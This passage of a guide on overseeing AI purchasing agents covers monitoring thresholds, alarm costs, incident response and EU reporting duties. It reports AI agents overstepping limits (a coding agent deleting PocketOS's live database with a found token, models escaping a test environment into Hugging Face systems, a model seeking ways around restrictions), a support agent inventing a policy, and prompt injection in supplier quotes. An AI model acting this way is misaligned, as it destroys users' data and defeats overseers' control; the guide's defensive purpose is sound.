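In May 2026, the committee responsible decided not to advance the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a narrower draft for further study. The draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof instead, such as convincing validation tests.

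The published version of the proposal "did not survive" public comment, as Bellin writes, but the committee kept working on its redraft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

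The new draft would probably not affect most of the furniture maker's log. An entry showing that the purchasing service sent an order at 09:12 records an event and involves no expert opinion. But suppose the furniture maker asked a model to analyse the log and offered the court the model's conclusion that a hidden instruction had caused the extra zero. That conclusion would have to pass the reliability test, because a human investigator would need expertise to reach it.

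The draft is still a useful guide to what judges may ask. According to its explanatory note, they are expected to consider which records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. The furniture maker could answer with its retention schedule and the results of its policy tests.

The supplier might also claim that the furniture maker fabricated the log with generative AI. The same committee is drafting a Rule 901(c) for such claims. Under the draft, the supplier would first need evidence of fabrication, and the furniture maker would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee discussed fabricated evidence in October but has not approved the draft. Possible grounds for suspicion include inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held a file.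 A hash that the auditor received on the evening of the order would be a strong answer to both.

The furniture maker should decide now who would sign the certificate under Rule 902(13). Keller can testify that she approved the order, but whoever signs the certificate must know how the purchasing service recorded it.

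## Monitor the AI agent's actions and act on warnings

The gate checks each action before it happens. Monitoring checks the allowed actions for problems afterwards, so it can use information that did not exist when the gate made its decision. Suppose an approved timber supplier's quotations contain text that steers the model towards more expensive boards. The gate allows every order because each one is below €2,000 and matches a workshop request. But after a month, the average price per board has risen from €12 to €15, and a program that reads the audit log can detect the increase.

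A monitor can stop further orders only if it is connected to the gate. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after a faulty software update sent unwanted orders to the stock market. The firm had a tool for monitoring risk, but the tool was not linked to order entry, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a case summary for law students. Orders kept going out after the firm had exceeded its own limits.

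### What to watch

Most of the useful signals are already in the purchasing service's log. The thresholds below assume that the AI agent normally places about 15 orders a week, worth €6,000 in total.

| Signal | What it may indicate | Warn someone | Suspend the AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused calls | Prompt injection, or a policy that no longer fits the work | 3 in a day | 3 in a row, or 10 in a day |
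| Spending that no person has approved | Repeated or unnecessary orders | €3,000 in a day | €6,000 in a day |
| New counterparties | Someone has tampered with the supplier list | Every first order | 3 new suppliers in a week |
| Reversals, such as cancellations and returns | Orders the workshop did not want | 2 in a week | 4 in a week |
| Complaints from suppliers or the workshop | Errors that leave no trace in the log | Every complaint | A person decides |
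| Mismatches with bank or supplier records | A false log entry, or an order that bypassed the gate | Every mismatch | Any order missing from the log |

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, also advises companies to watch which tools an agent chooses and how often it refers a decision to a person. A fall in referrals can be as important as a rise. If no order needs approval for a month, the workshop may have needed less timber, or the agent may have started splitting its orders in a way that the policy does not catch.

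These thresholds are guesses until the company knows what a normal week looks like. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes this as a common problem. Participants in NIST's workshops wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds", and some were unsure what to do after a monitor found an anomaly. The furniture maker can test its thresholds on several months of past orders and adjust any that ordinary weeks would have triggered repeatedly.

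### Compare the log with outside records

Each morning, a program compares the previous day's log with the supplier's list of confirmed orders. The result could look like this:

| Order | Furniture maker's log | Supplier's list | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PO-2026-0391 | €4,800 | €4,800 | The records match |
| PO-2026-0392 | €480 | Nothing | The order may never have arrived |
| PO-2026-0393 | €1,200 | €1,260 | The supplier added €60 for delivery, which the gate did not count |
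| No number | Nothing | €960 | Someone or something ordered without using the purchasing service |

The last row is the most serious because the order never went through the gate. An employee may have placed it by telephone, but until someone checks, it is also possible that the AI agent found a second route to the supplier. The first row shows an error that this method cannot detect. PO-2026-0391, the order for 400 boards, has the same wrong quantity in both companies' records.

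A second comparison, with the bank statement, should find no payments by the AI agent at all, since the mandate forbids them.

Investment firms that trade by algorithm have had to make such comparisons for years. The UK version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, requires them to reconcile their own trading logs with records from trading venues, brokers and others. They must do this in real time if the other side supplies its information that way. The regulation is a useful model for timber purchases, although it does not apply to them, because it covers programs that place binding orders faster than people can check them. A furniture maker that waits for the supplier's monthly invoice could discover a second route four weeks late, so it should ask for a daily list.

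### The arithmetic of alarms

The furniture maker has few enough orders for someone to look at every warning. A large retailer does not. Suppose its refund agent takes 20,000 actions a day, of which 10 are wrong. The agent deals with consumers, so the CMA would expect the retailer to monitor it. The monitor catches 90% of the wrong actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- Real errors flagged: 90% of 10 = 9
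- Correct actions flagged: 1% of 19,990 = about 200
- Total: about 209 alarms, of which one in 23 is real

At 5 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 17 hours a day, or more than two employees' working time.

A monitor that caught all 10 errors would still raise 210 alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of correct actions instead of 1%, it would raise about 29 alarms, which would take less than two and a half hours to review. The retailer should therefore try to reduce false alarms before paying for better detection.

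It can also stop treating all alarms alike. AWS warns that treating them alike will lead teams to ignore genuine problems. At €40 an hour, a 5-minute review costs €3.33, and finding one real error takes 23 reviews on average, or about €77. Reviewing an alarm about a €20 refund therefore usually costs more than it saves.

Reversibility determines how soon someone should look. If the retailer can still cancel a refund before the evening payment run, a review that afternoon can save the money. If the money has already gone, a review can only help to prevent the next error, so it can wait until tomorrow. The 209 alarms might divide like this:

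| Refund | Alarms | Review | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over €80, retailer can still cancel it | 40 | All, before the payment run | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Over €80, money already gone | 20 | All, the next day | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Up to €80 | 149 | A random 15 | 1 hour 15 minutes |

The total falls from about 17 hours to 6 hours 15 minutes, and only the first group is urgent. If real errors are spread evenly among the alarms, the retailer will miss about six small ones a day, which cost at most €480. But small errors can share a cause, so the retailer should also watch their number. If the third group suddenly grows from 149 to 400, someone should investigate, even though each refund is small.

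All of this depends on the 90% detection rate, which is hard to measure. On an average day, the 19,791 actions that raise no alarm contain one error. Someone who checks 200 of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. Rao and colleagues note that the reliable answers needed to check a system's output are often late, expensive or unavailable. The retailer can instead add 100 fake refunds with known errors to a copy of the log and count how many the monitor flags. This test will overstate the detection rate if the fake errors are easier to spot than real ones.

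### Who must receive a warning

Before the market opened and Knight Capital's losses began, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automated emails identifying an error, but nobody acted on them, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the firm had not designed the emails as alerts, so employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

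A warning therefore needs a named recipient, a deadline and a consequence if nobody answers. For the purchasing agent, these rules would be enough:

- Anna Keller receives every warning and must respond within 30 minutes during working hours. Her deputy takes over when she is away.
- The finance director receives the same warnings. Some concern orders that Keller approved herself, and she shouldn't be the only judge of those.
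- Each of them can suspend the AI agent alone, without asking the IT department or waiting for proof of a fault.
- If nobody responds in time, the gate holds all new orders.
- The AI agent places no orders at night or at weekends, because nobody is there to answer a warning.

The trading regulation also divides this work between the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to the trader. It requires firms to test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.

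A timber buyer doesn't need an alert within five seconds, but 30 minutes can be too long. If the AI agent placed a €2,000 order every five minutes, it would reach its weekly limit after 25 minutes, but the automatic threshold of €6,000 would stop it after ten minutes.

### When to suspend automatically

Two existing rules for automatic suspension use simple counts. Under the trading regulation, a firm's system must disable itself after a set number of repeated executions, and only a designated employee can switch it back on. Claude Code stops approving actions automatically if its check blocks three in a row or 20 in a session, and a person then has to approve them. If no person is present, the program stops. A single block could be a false alarm, so the agent may first look for a safer way to do the task.

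Suspending the agent unnecessarily also costs money. Suppose the retailer suspends its refund agent for an hour and about 833 customers have to wait. If one in 20 calls to complain and each call costs €6, the suspension costs about €250. If the agent is paying every refund twice and the average refund is €40, letting it run for another hour would cost about €33,000. Suspending the agent is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above roughly 0.75%. The usual 10 errors a day cost only about €17 an hour, which justifies improving the agent but not stopping it.

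A partial suspension disrupts less work than a complete one. The furniture maker's gate can hold every order for Keller while the AI agent continues to ask for prices. If she stops the agent completely, someone else has to meet its deadlines.

### How well monitoring works in practice

Companies have published few detection rates from AI agents in real use, and the best figures come from coding. Anthropic's automated check is part of a gate because it runs before an action, but a company could use the same kind of model to review a log afterwards. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

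The check uses a fast filter to flag suspicious actions and a slower second stage to reason about them. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of improper actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage raised misses to 17% but cut false alarms to 0.4%. At the refund agent's volume, the fast filter alone would raise about 1,700 alarms a day, and both stages together about 88. Using both would save the retailer roughly 135 hours of review a day but miss about one more error daily.

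The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The miss rate was far higher on the deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A purchasing monitor could make the same mistake by treating Keller's approval of one large order as approval of the next.

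Anthropic has also published figures on coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded these sessions and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. These rates are similar to the refund agent's 9 in 209, and they mean that more than nine in ten flagged sessions contained no such harm. However, the systems may have flagged some of those sessions for other good reasons, and the figures do not show how many harmful sessions the systems missed.

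Checking single actions can miss a problem that develops over many steps. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that worked for long periods and kept looking for ways around restrictions. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it until the user has checked it. When OpenAI repeated some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity. It used only a small set of tasks and gave no detection rate.

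### Why groups of AI agents check less

AI agents in a group often check less than one working alone, which is a problem for a company that wants them to check each other's work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

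The teams' programs caught far fewer cases with three of the five models. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model search the transcripts for three behaviours: testing the finished program on patient records, discovering that it missed patients, and trying to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did all three less often than a single agent. Each agent tended to finish its own part and leave the whole program to the others. Across all five models, single agents outperformed teams by 24 points, but by only 4 after the analysis accounted for these behaviours. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so this is good evidence for the explanation but not proof.

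They then tried several remedies on the teams:

| Change | Average gain in cases caught |
| --- | --- |
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 points, possibly due to chance |
| Written safety specification from the manager agent | 15.2 points |
| One agent as safety lead, with power to change any part | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 points |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't either.

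The written specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program. It seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts, which may be why it worked well with a safety lead. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the combination was again the most reliable remedy, but Opus 4.6 was still 8 points below a single agent.

The study covered only Claude models, and its tasks were designed to make safety and cost conflict. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found the same general problem across 12 tasks. If the furniture maker uses separate agents for prices, orders and deliveries, it should make one of them responsible for checking each purchase from the workshop's request to the delivered boards. That agent needs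 a written description of what counts as a failure and the power to put an order on hold, and Keller still receives the warnings.

### What to test again after a change

A more capable model can do worse at a particular job. Mythos Preview, the most capable model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news task. Good results with one agent, model or task therefore don't justify skipping tests after a change.

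| Change | What to test before real orders resume |
| --- | --- |
| New model or model version | Past requests, quotations with hidden instructions, and the monitor's thresholds |
| New wording in the prompt | Past requests, especially those the wording was meant to improve |
| New or changed tool | Past requests, the policy's test plan, and whether the tool opens a route around the gate |
| Several agents instead of one | Complete purchases with all the agents working together |
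| New monitor or new thresholds | Old logs with known errors |

Providers may change a model without the deployer doing anything. Participants in NIST's workshops found it hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before they took effect. The log records the model version, so the gate can hold all orders when an untested version appears. The trading regulation requires a record of what changed, when, who made each change and who approved it. The furniture maker should keep the same record so that Keller can see whether a rise in returns began with a new model.

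Testing for a rare error takes many cases. If 200 test refunds contain no error, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%. To be reasonably sure that a new model makes no more than the current 10 errors in 20,000 actions, the retailer would need about 6,000 refunds without an error, and checking them by hand would take 500 hours. Running the old and new models on the same past requests and reviewing only the cases in which their tool calls differ takes less time. If they differ in 2% of 6,000 cases, the retailer would have 120 cases to review, which would take 10 hours. This method won't reveal errors that both models make.

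The furniture maker does not have 6,000 past orders, so it can instead lower the approval threshold from €2,000 to €500 for the first month with a new model. Keller then sees more of the model's orders before it spends larger sums without approval. When an error gets through, the company should add it to the tests for the next change, as OpenAI did with the failures it found in use.

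## Respond when an AI agent has acted wrongly

When a warning turns out to be real, or any other incident occurs, the furniture maker has to prevent further damage before it investigates the cause. An incident is an event in which an AI agent acts outside its mandate, or causes or nearly causes harm. Anna Keller normally leads the response. If she approved the action herself, the finance director should lead instead.

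### The procedure

1. Stop new actions. Keller sets the gate to hold every call that changes something outside the company, which is quicker than looking for the fault. She also pauses any program that acts later on the AI agent's output, such as a queue of approved orders or an automatic retry.
2. Revoke credentials. The login service cancels the AI agent's tokens and any tokens derived from them. An engineer changes every password the AI agent could have read, because it may have found a route around the gate.
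3. Preserve the evidence. The engineer copies the log, the prompts, the documents the model read and the record of reserved money, and notes the exact versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy. Someone switches off automatic deletion and asks the provider to keep its records too.
4. Find every affected transaction. One wrong order may be the first of several with the same cause, so the search goes back to the last day on which the AI agent is known to have worked correctly. It includes suppliers' lists and bank statements, since the log does not show an order that bypassed the gate.
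5. Limit the legal effect. For each wrong transaction, a person writes to the counterparty to withdraw, reject or dispute it. The warehouse and the accounts department learn at the same time which goods not to use and which invoices not to pay.
6. Notify everyone else who needs to know. This usually means the workshop, the provider and the insurer, and sometimes customers or an authority.
7. Repair the damage and its cause. The company corrects its records, replaces what is missing and fixes the fault.
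8. Decide whether to restart, and with what limits.

The steps after the first two can overlap. If the supplier will start cutting timber in 20 minutes, one person should phone the supplier while another copies the log. Switching off the AI agent's computer is a poor substitute for the first step because it can erase data the program held only in memory.

Knight Capital tried to repair its trading software without shutting it down. The SEC found that engineers removed the new code from seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse by activating a defective old function on those servers too. The firm had no written procedure for such an incident.

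### Stopping the model does not undo its actions

Once an order is in the supplier's system, the supplier's computer will process it even if the furniture maker has switched off the AI agent that placed it, revoked the agent's tokens and deleted its mandate. To undo the order, the furniture maker must exercise a right to cancel or get the supplier's agreement, and it may have little time to do either.

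| Already sent | What may undo it | Until when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order the supplier has not accepted | Withdrawing the offer | Often until the supplier accepts, but German law usually holds a buyer to an offer for a reasonable time |
| Order the supplier has accepted | A right to cancel in the contract, or the supplier's consent | The contract's deadline |
| Bank transfer scheduled for a later date | Cancelling the instruction | In the EU, normally the end of the previous business day |
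| Completed bank transfer | A refund by the recipient, or a legal claim | Nothing guarantees a refund, and an instant euro transfer arrives within ten seconds |
| Notice ending a contract | A withdrawal | Usually only if it arrives before or together with the notice; after that, the other side has to agree |

A counterparty or market may be willing to reverse very little. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight Capital's trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved especially far. The firm had to sell or buy back the rest at a loss.

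A reversal can also be a binding act. A cancellation sent for the wrong order could put the furniture maker in breach of a contract it wanted to keep. The AI agent should therefore not correct its own mistakes. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab of the cloud company Railway observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse. The post contains no figures for this, but the precaution takes little effort. A person checks the order's current status with the supplier and then approves each reversal by order number.

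### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It stored its data with Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the loss of that data to Friday, 24 April 2026.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account. Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a unit of storage. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single request to Railway, which deleted the live database in nine seconds.

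The agent had rules against taking destructive actions unless asked. When Crane asked it to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession. Like other reasoning from a model, it is weak evidence of the cause, but the deletion request and the missing database are not in doubt.

#### Two disputed points

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but its website did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. Abdelwahab describes the narrower tokens as limited by where they work, not by which actions they allow. A narrower token might therefore still have been able to delete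 storage in its own environment. In that case, it would not have helped if PocketOS needed the token for live domains.

Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane found that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so the deletion removed them too, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another location for every customer. The disaster backups saved the data, but customers cannot plan to use backups they do not know about.

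#### The recovery

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored its old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Because the backup was old, PocketOS customers who had joined in the last three months no longer had an account in the database, but the payment service was still billing them.

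Railway then recovered the data. Crane confirmed this in a message of 27 April, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies said the data was back. The restoration took about an hour, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*. If so, most of the delay came from finding out that recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

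#### A control for each step

| What happened | What would have prevented it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent chose deletion as a repair | A gate that holds every deletion for a person, instead of a rule in the prompt |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | A sandbox that hides other files, and no permanent tokens on disk |
| A token for domains could delete storage | A token limited to managing domains |
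| The agent confused staging with live data | Separate accounts for the two environments |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | A delay, or confirmation by a person through another channel |
| The volume's backups disappeared with it | A recent copy with a different company, under credentials the agent cannot reach |
| PocketOS waited more than 30 hours for an answer | A recovery time in the contract, and a practice restoration |

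The first control is harder to build than it looks. The agent used a general command for sending requests over the internet, not a tool called "delete volume", so a gate that checked only tool names would have let the request through. Limits on the token and a delay at Railway are more dependable because they work whichever command the agent uses.

Railway's dashboard already had such a delay, of 48 hours, but its programming interface did not. Another customer had run into the same difference 11 days before PocketOS did. *Postgress volume lost* (2026) is a thread on Railway's support forum about that customer's deletion on 13 April. A Railway employee replied there that deletions through the interface were immediate and permanent. Railway added the delay to the interface only after the PocketOS incident. A company should record a complaint like that customer's as an incident even when its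 software worked as documented.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection for AI tools and claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" there. The connection has a fixed set of functions and short-lived tokens, so it is safer than a permanent token in a file. But the PocketOS agent used a different route, which stays open if a customer installs the new connection without deleting the old tokens.

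### A false policy from a support agent

A year earlier, in April 2025, Cursor users noticed that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to Cursor's customer support, and an AI agent that signed itself "Sam" replied that each subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy. The user posted the reply on Reddit, and others wrote that they were cancelling their subscriptions.

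A Cursor employee corrected the statement on Reddit about three hours later. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised, said the user had received a refund, and announced that the company would label support emails written by AI. Engineers also looked into the login fault that had prompted the question.

Switching off the support agent would not have corrected the email. A public correction reaches only customers who see it, so the company should also search all its sent messages for the same claim and write to each recipient. A gate could have prevented the error by letting the agent quote only approved policies and holding any other statement about a customer's rights. If the invented policy had promised customers something, the company might have had to honour it or pay compensation, as Air Canada did.

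### A timed drill: €2,400 over the weekly limit

The furniture maker can practise the procedure on the weekly-total case, using a copy of the purchasing service and a colleague who plays the timber supplier. An engineer first disables the step that reserves money. In the exercise, one order for €4,800 went out on Monday. On Wednesday at 10:00, two copies of the AI agent each propose another order for the same amount. Keller approves both because each screen shows a weekly total of €9,600. By 10:08 the supplier has confirmed all three orders, and the true total is €14,400.

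| Time | Action | How to tell that it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:10 | A warning reaches Keller and the finance director | It shows €14,400 for the last seven days |
| 10:12 | Keller sets the gate to hold | A test order stays on hold |
| 10:15 | The finance director takes over, and the login service revokes the tokens | A request with an old token fails |
| 10:25 | An engineer copies the log and notes all versions | Somebody else can open the copy and check its hashes |
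| 10:35 | The finance director compares the log with the supplier's list | Both show the same three orders |
| 10:40 | The finance director telephones the supplier | The supplier agrees to stop work on one order |
| 10:50 | A written rejection goes out | The supplier acknowledges it |
| 10:55 | The warehouse and the accounts department receive instructions | Each can explain what to do if the goods arrive |

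#### Which order to cancel

At 10:35, the finance director has this information:

| Order | Supplier's progress | When the workshop needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, placed on Monday | Delivered | Now |
| B, confirmed on Wednesday at 10:07 | Cutting has begun | Next week |
| C, confirmed on Wednesday at 10:08 | Not started | February |

The furniture maker should cancel order C. That order took the total over the limit, so it is the only one the furniture maker may have a right to refuse. It is also the cheapest to stop and the least urgent. Cancelling it reduces the weekly total to €9,600. Halving it would bring the total to exactly €12,000, but the workshop doesn't need any of the goods until February. Order A drops out of the seven-day total the following Monday, and the furniture maker can then order again within the limit.

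The choice would be harder if the supplier had shipped order C but had not started order B. Cancelling B would bring spending back within the limit, but B was within the mandate, so the supplier would have to agree to cancel it.

#### What to tell the supplier

The finance director should write the message personally. This version assumes that the framework contract contains the weekly limit and the right to reject an unexpected outcome within one working day:

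```text
Subject: Rejection of order C - please stop work

Our automated purchasing system placed order C for €4,800 today. The order brings our total for the last seven days to €14,400, above the €12,000 limit in our framework contract.

We reject order C under the contract's clause on unexpected
outcomes. Please do not cut or ship these goods, and confirm by
15:00 today that work has stopped.

Orders A and B are not affected. If goods from order C arrive, we
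will store them unused for you to collect.
```

The message identifies the order, the limit and the right that the company relies on. It contains no speculation about the cause, which nobody has established at 10:50, and no request for a discount on order C, because negotiating the price could suggest that the furniture maker means to keep the goods. Without a framework contract, the finance director can only request cancellation, reserve the company's rights and offer to pay the supplier's reasonable costs.

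Keller approved order C, so the supplier could argue that a purchasing manager with authority to buy had placed it. Relying on the contractual right to reject is therefore safer than arguing about the AI agent's authority, and the one-working-day deadline matters more than any other time in the drill.

#### Silence and delivery

If order C was unauthorised, the furniture maker can still ratify it by its conduct. From 10:10 it knows the important facts, so the supplier could treat continued silence as consent. National laws differ on what silence means. Under section 177 of the German Civil Code, if the supplier formally asks whether the furniture maker ratifies the contract, silence for two weeks counts as refusal. But German courts can treat a business as agreeing if it doesn't respond to a letter confirming the terms of a deal. The furniture maker can avoid this uncertainty by promptly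 rejecting the order in writing.

Delivery creates a greater risk because the employee who receives the boards may not know about the dispute. Signing for them proves mainly that they arrived, but using them could ratify the purchase. Warehouse staff should refuse the delivery if they can. Otherwise, they should write on the delivery slip that the company rejects the order, and store the boards separately. Drills should test warehouse staff as well as the purchasing department, with an unannounced call to the warehouse saying that a lorry has arrived.

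#### Whether to restart

The AI agent can go back to asking for prices the same day, since the fault doesn't affect enquiries and enquiries aren't binding on anyone. Before it places orders again, the engineer restores the reservation step and runs the test with two simultaneous orders several hundred times. The finance director approves the restart rather than Keller, who will be under pressure from the workshop to get its materials. For the first week, the company runs only one copy of the AI agent and Keller approves every order.

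If nobody can find the cause, the AI agent should keep asking for prices but leave ordering to people, because an unexplained fault may return at a larger scale.

The company should repeat the drill at least once a year with a different complication each time, such as Keller being on holiday or the supplier not answering the phone. The drill's most useful findings are often small problems. For example, a team may lose 30 minutes because the supplier's number is stored only in the system it has just shut down.

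### Who must report what, and when

Many wrongful purchases trigger no report under any law specific to AI. The three timber orders are a matter between two companies, and buying timber is not a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. The furniture maker has to tell its supplier, and perhaps its insurer, but no AI regulator. Other incidents can trigger one or more of these duties:

| Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
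| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73: serious incident with a high-risk system | Provider | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely, at most 15 days after learning of the incident |
| The same, if a person has died | Provider | Same authority | Immediately on suspecting a link, at most 10 days |
| The same, for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider | Same authority | Immediately, at most 2 days |
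| GDPR, Article 33: personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The company that decides how and why to use the data | Data protection authority | Within 72 hours of learning of it, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34: breach with a high risk to people | The same company | The people affected | Without undue delay |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA): major IT incident at a bank, insurer or other financial company | The financial company | Its financial supervisor | First notice 4 hours after classifying the incident as major and at most 24 hours after learning of it; update 72 hours after the first notice; final report one month after the update |
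| Cyber Resilience Act: severe security incident or actively exploited flaw in a digital product | Manufacturer | National computer security team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours |

The last duty is the newest. It has applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

A "serious incident" under the AI Act is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under *Article 73*, a provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must investigate, but until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Replacing a faulty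 model too soon could break that rule, which is another reason to preserve the evidence before starting repairs.

The duties in Article 73 apply to providers. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the Article 73 duties fall on the deployer. According to Orrick, providers that the EU's AI Office supervises exclusively, such as a company that builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, report to that office instead of a national authority.

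#### When Article 73 applies

Article 73 will cover practically no AI systems until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain those rules. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the amendments do not expressly change its starting date, which many summaries still give as 2 August 2026.

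On that reading, reporting starts when the logging duties do, on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same dates specifically for incident reporting. This interpretation is more convincing, but a provider whose system might qualify should confirm it with its national authority.

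The Commission's guidance is not final either. The AI Act required it by August 2025, but the Commission did not open a consultation on the draft until 26 September 2025, and comments closed on 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the final version has not yet been published. Latvijas Banka, whose page takes account of the 2026 amendments, also lists it as a draft. Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the guidance to apply from August 2026, but the amendments have superseded that date. The draft is still useful for preparation because it explains when a provider "becomes aware" of an incident and how the duty to report fits with other reporting rules.

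#### Applying the other duties

A deletion like the one at PocketOS would probably not count as a serious incident under Article 73, because a general coding agent is not normally a high-risk system. It could still be a personal data breach under the GDPR, which covers accidental loss as well as theft, because rental bookings contain names and contact details. If this happened to European rental companies, the software company would have to tell them without undue delay, and each would have to assess whether to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours, including weekends. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version is in force.

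The furniture maker could face the same duty if its AI agent emailed the carpenter's message about his operation to another supplier. The company would have disclosed health data, even though the email involved no payment and the gate might have recorded it as an approved forecast.

In finance, the effect on the service matters more than the purpose of the purchase. If a bank's refund agent pays thousands of customers twice because of a software fault, the bank must assess whether the incident is "major" under DORA, based on criteria such as the number of customers affected and the financial loss. One wrong refund would normally fall far below the threshold for a major incident. If a major incident affects customers' financial interests, the bank must also inform those customers without undue delay.

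### When authorities ask for the records

An authority can demand information from a company even if the company had no duty to report the incident. In the US, the FTC can ask for a company's records without a law on AI incidents, because it has a general power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that Zweifel-Keegan reported shows the agency's interest in safety controls on AI agents.

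The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent safety incidents, including how many occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). OpenAI had already told the public and the EU's AI Office about one of them. In July, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required a report of this incident but might not require reports of future ones. These reporting rules apply to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models and are separate from Article 73.

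A furniture maker is unlikely to face such demands. A retailer whose refund agent wrongly rejected thousands of claims is more likely to, and investigators looking into a provider could also question its business customers. Once a demand arrives or seems likely, the company must also keep the chat messages between the employees who handled the incident.

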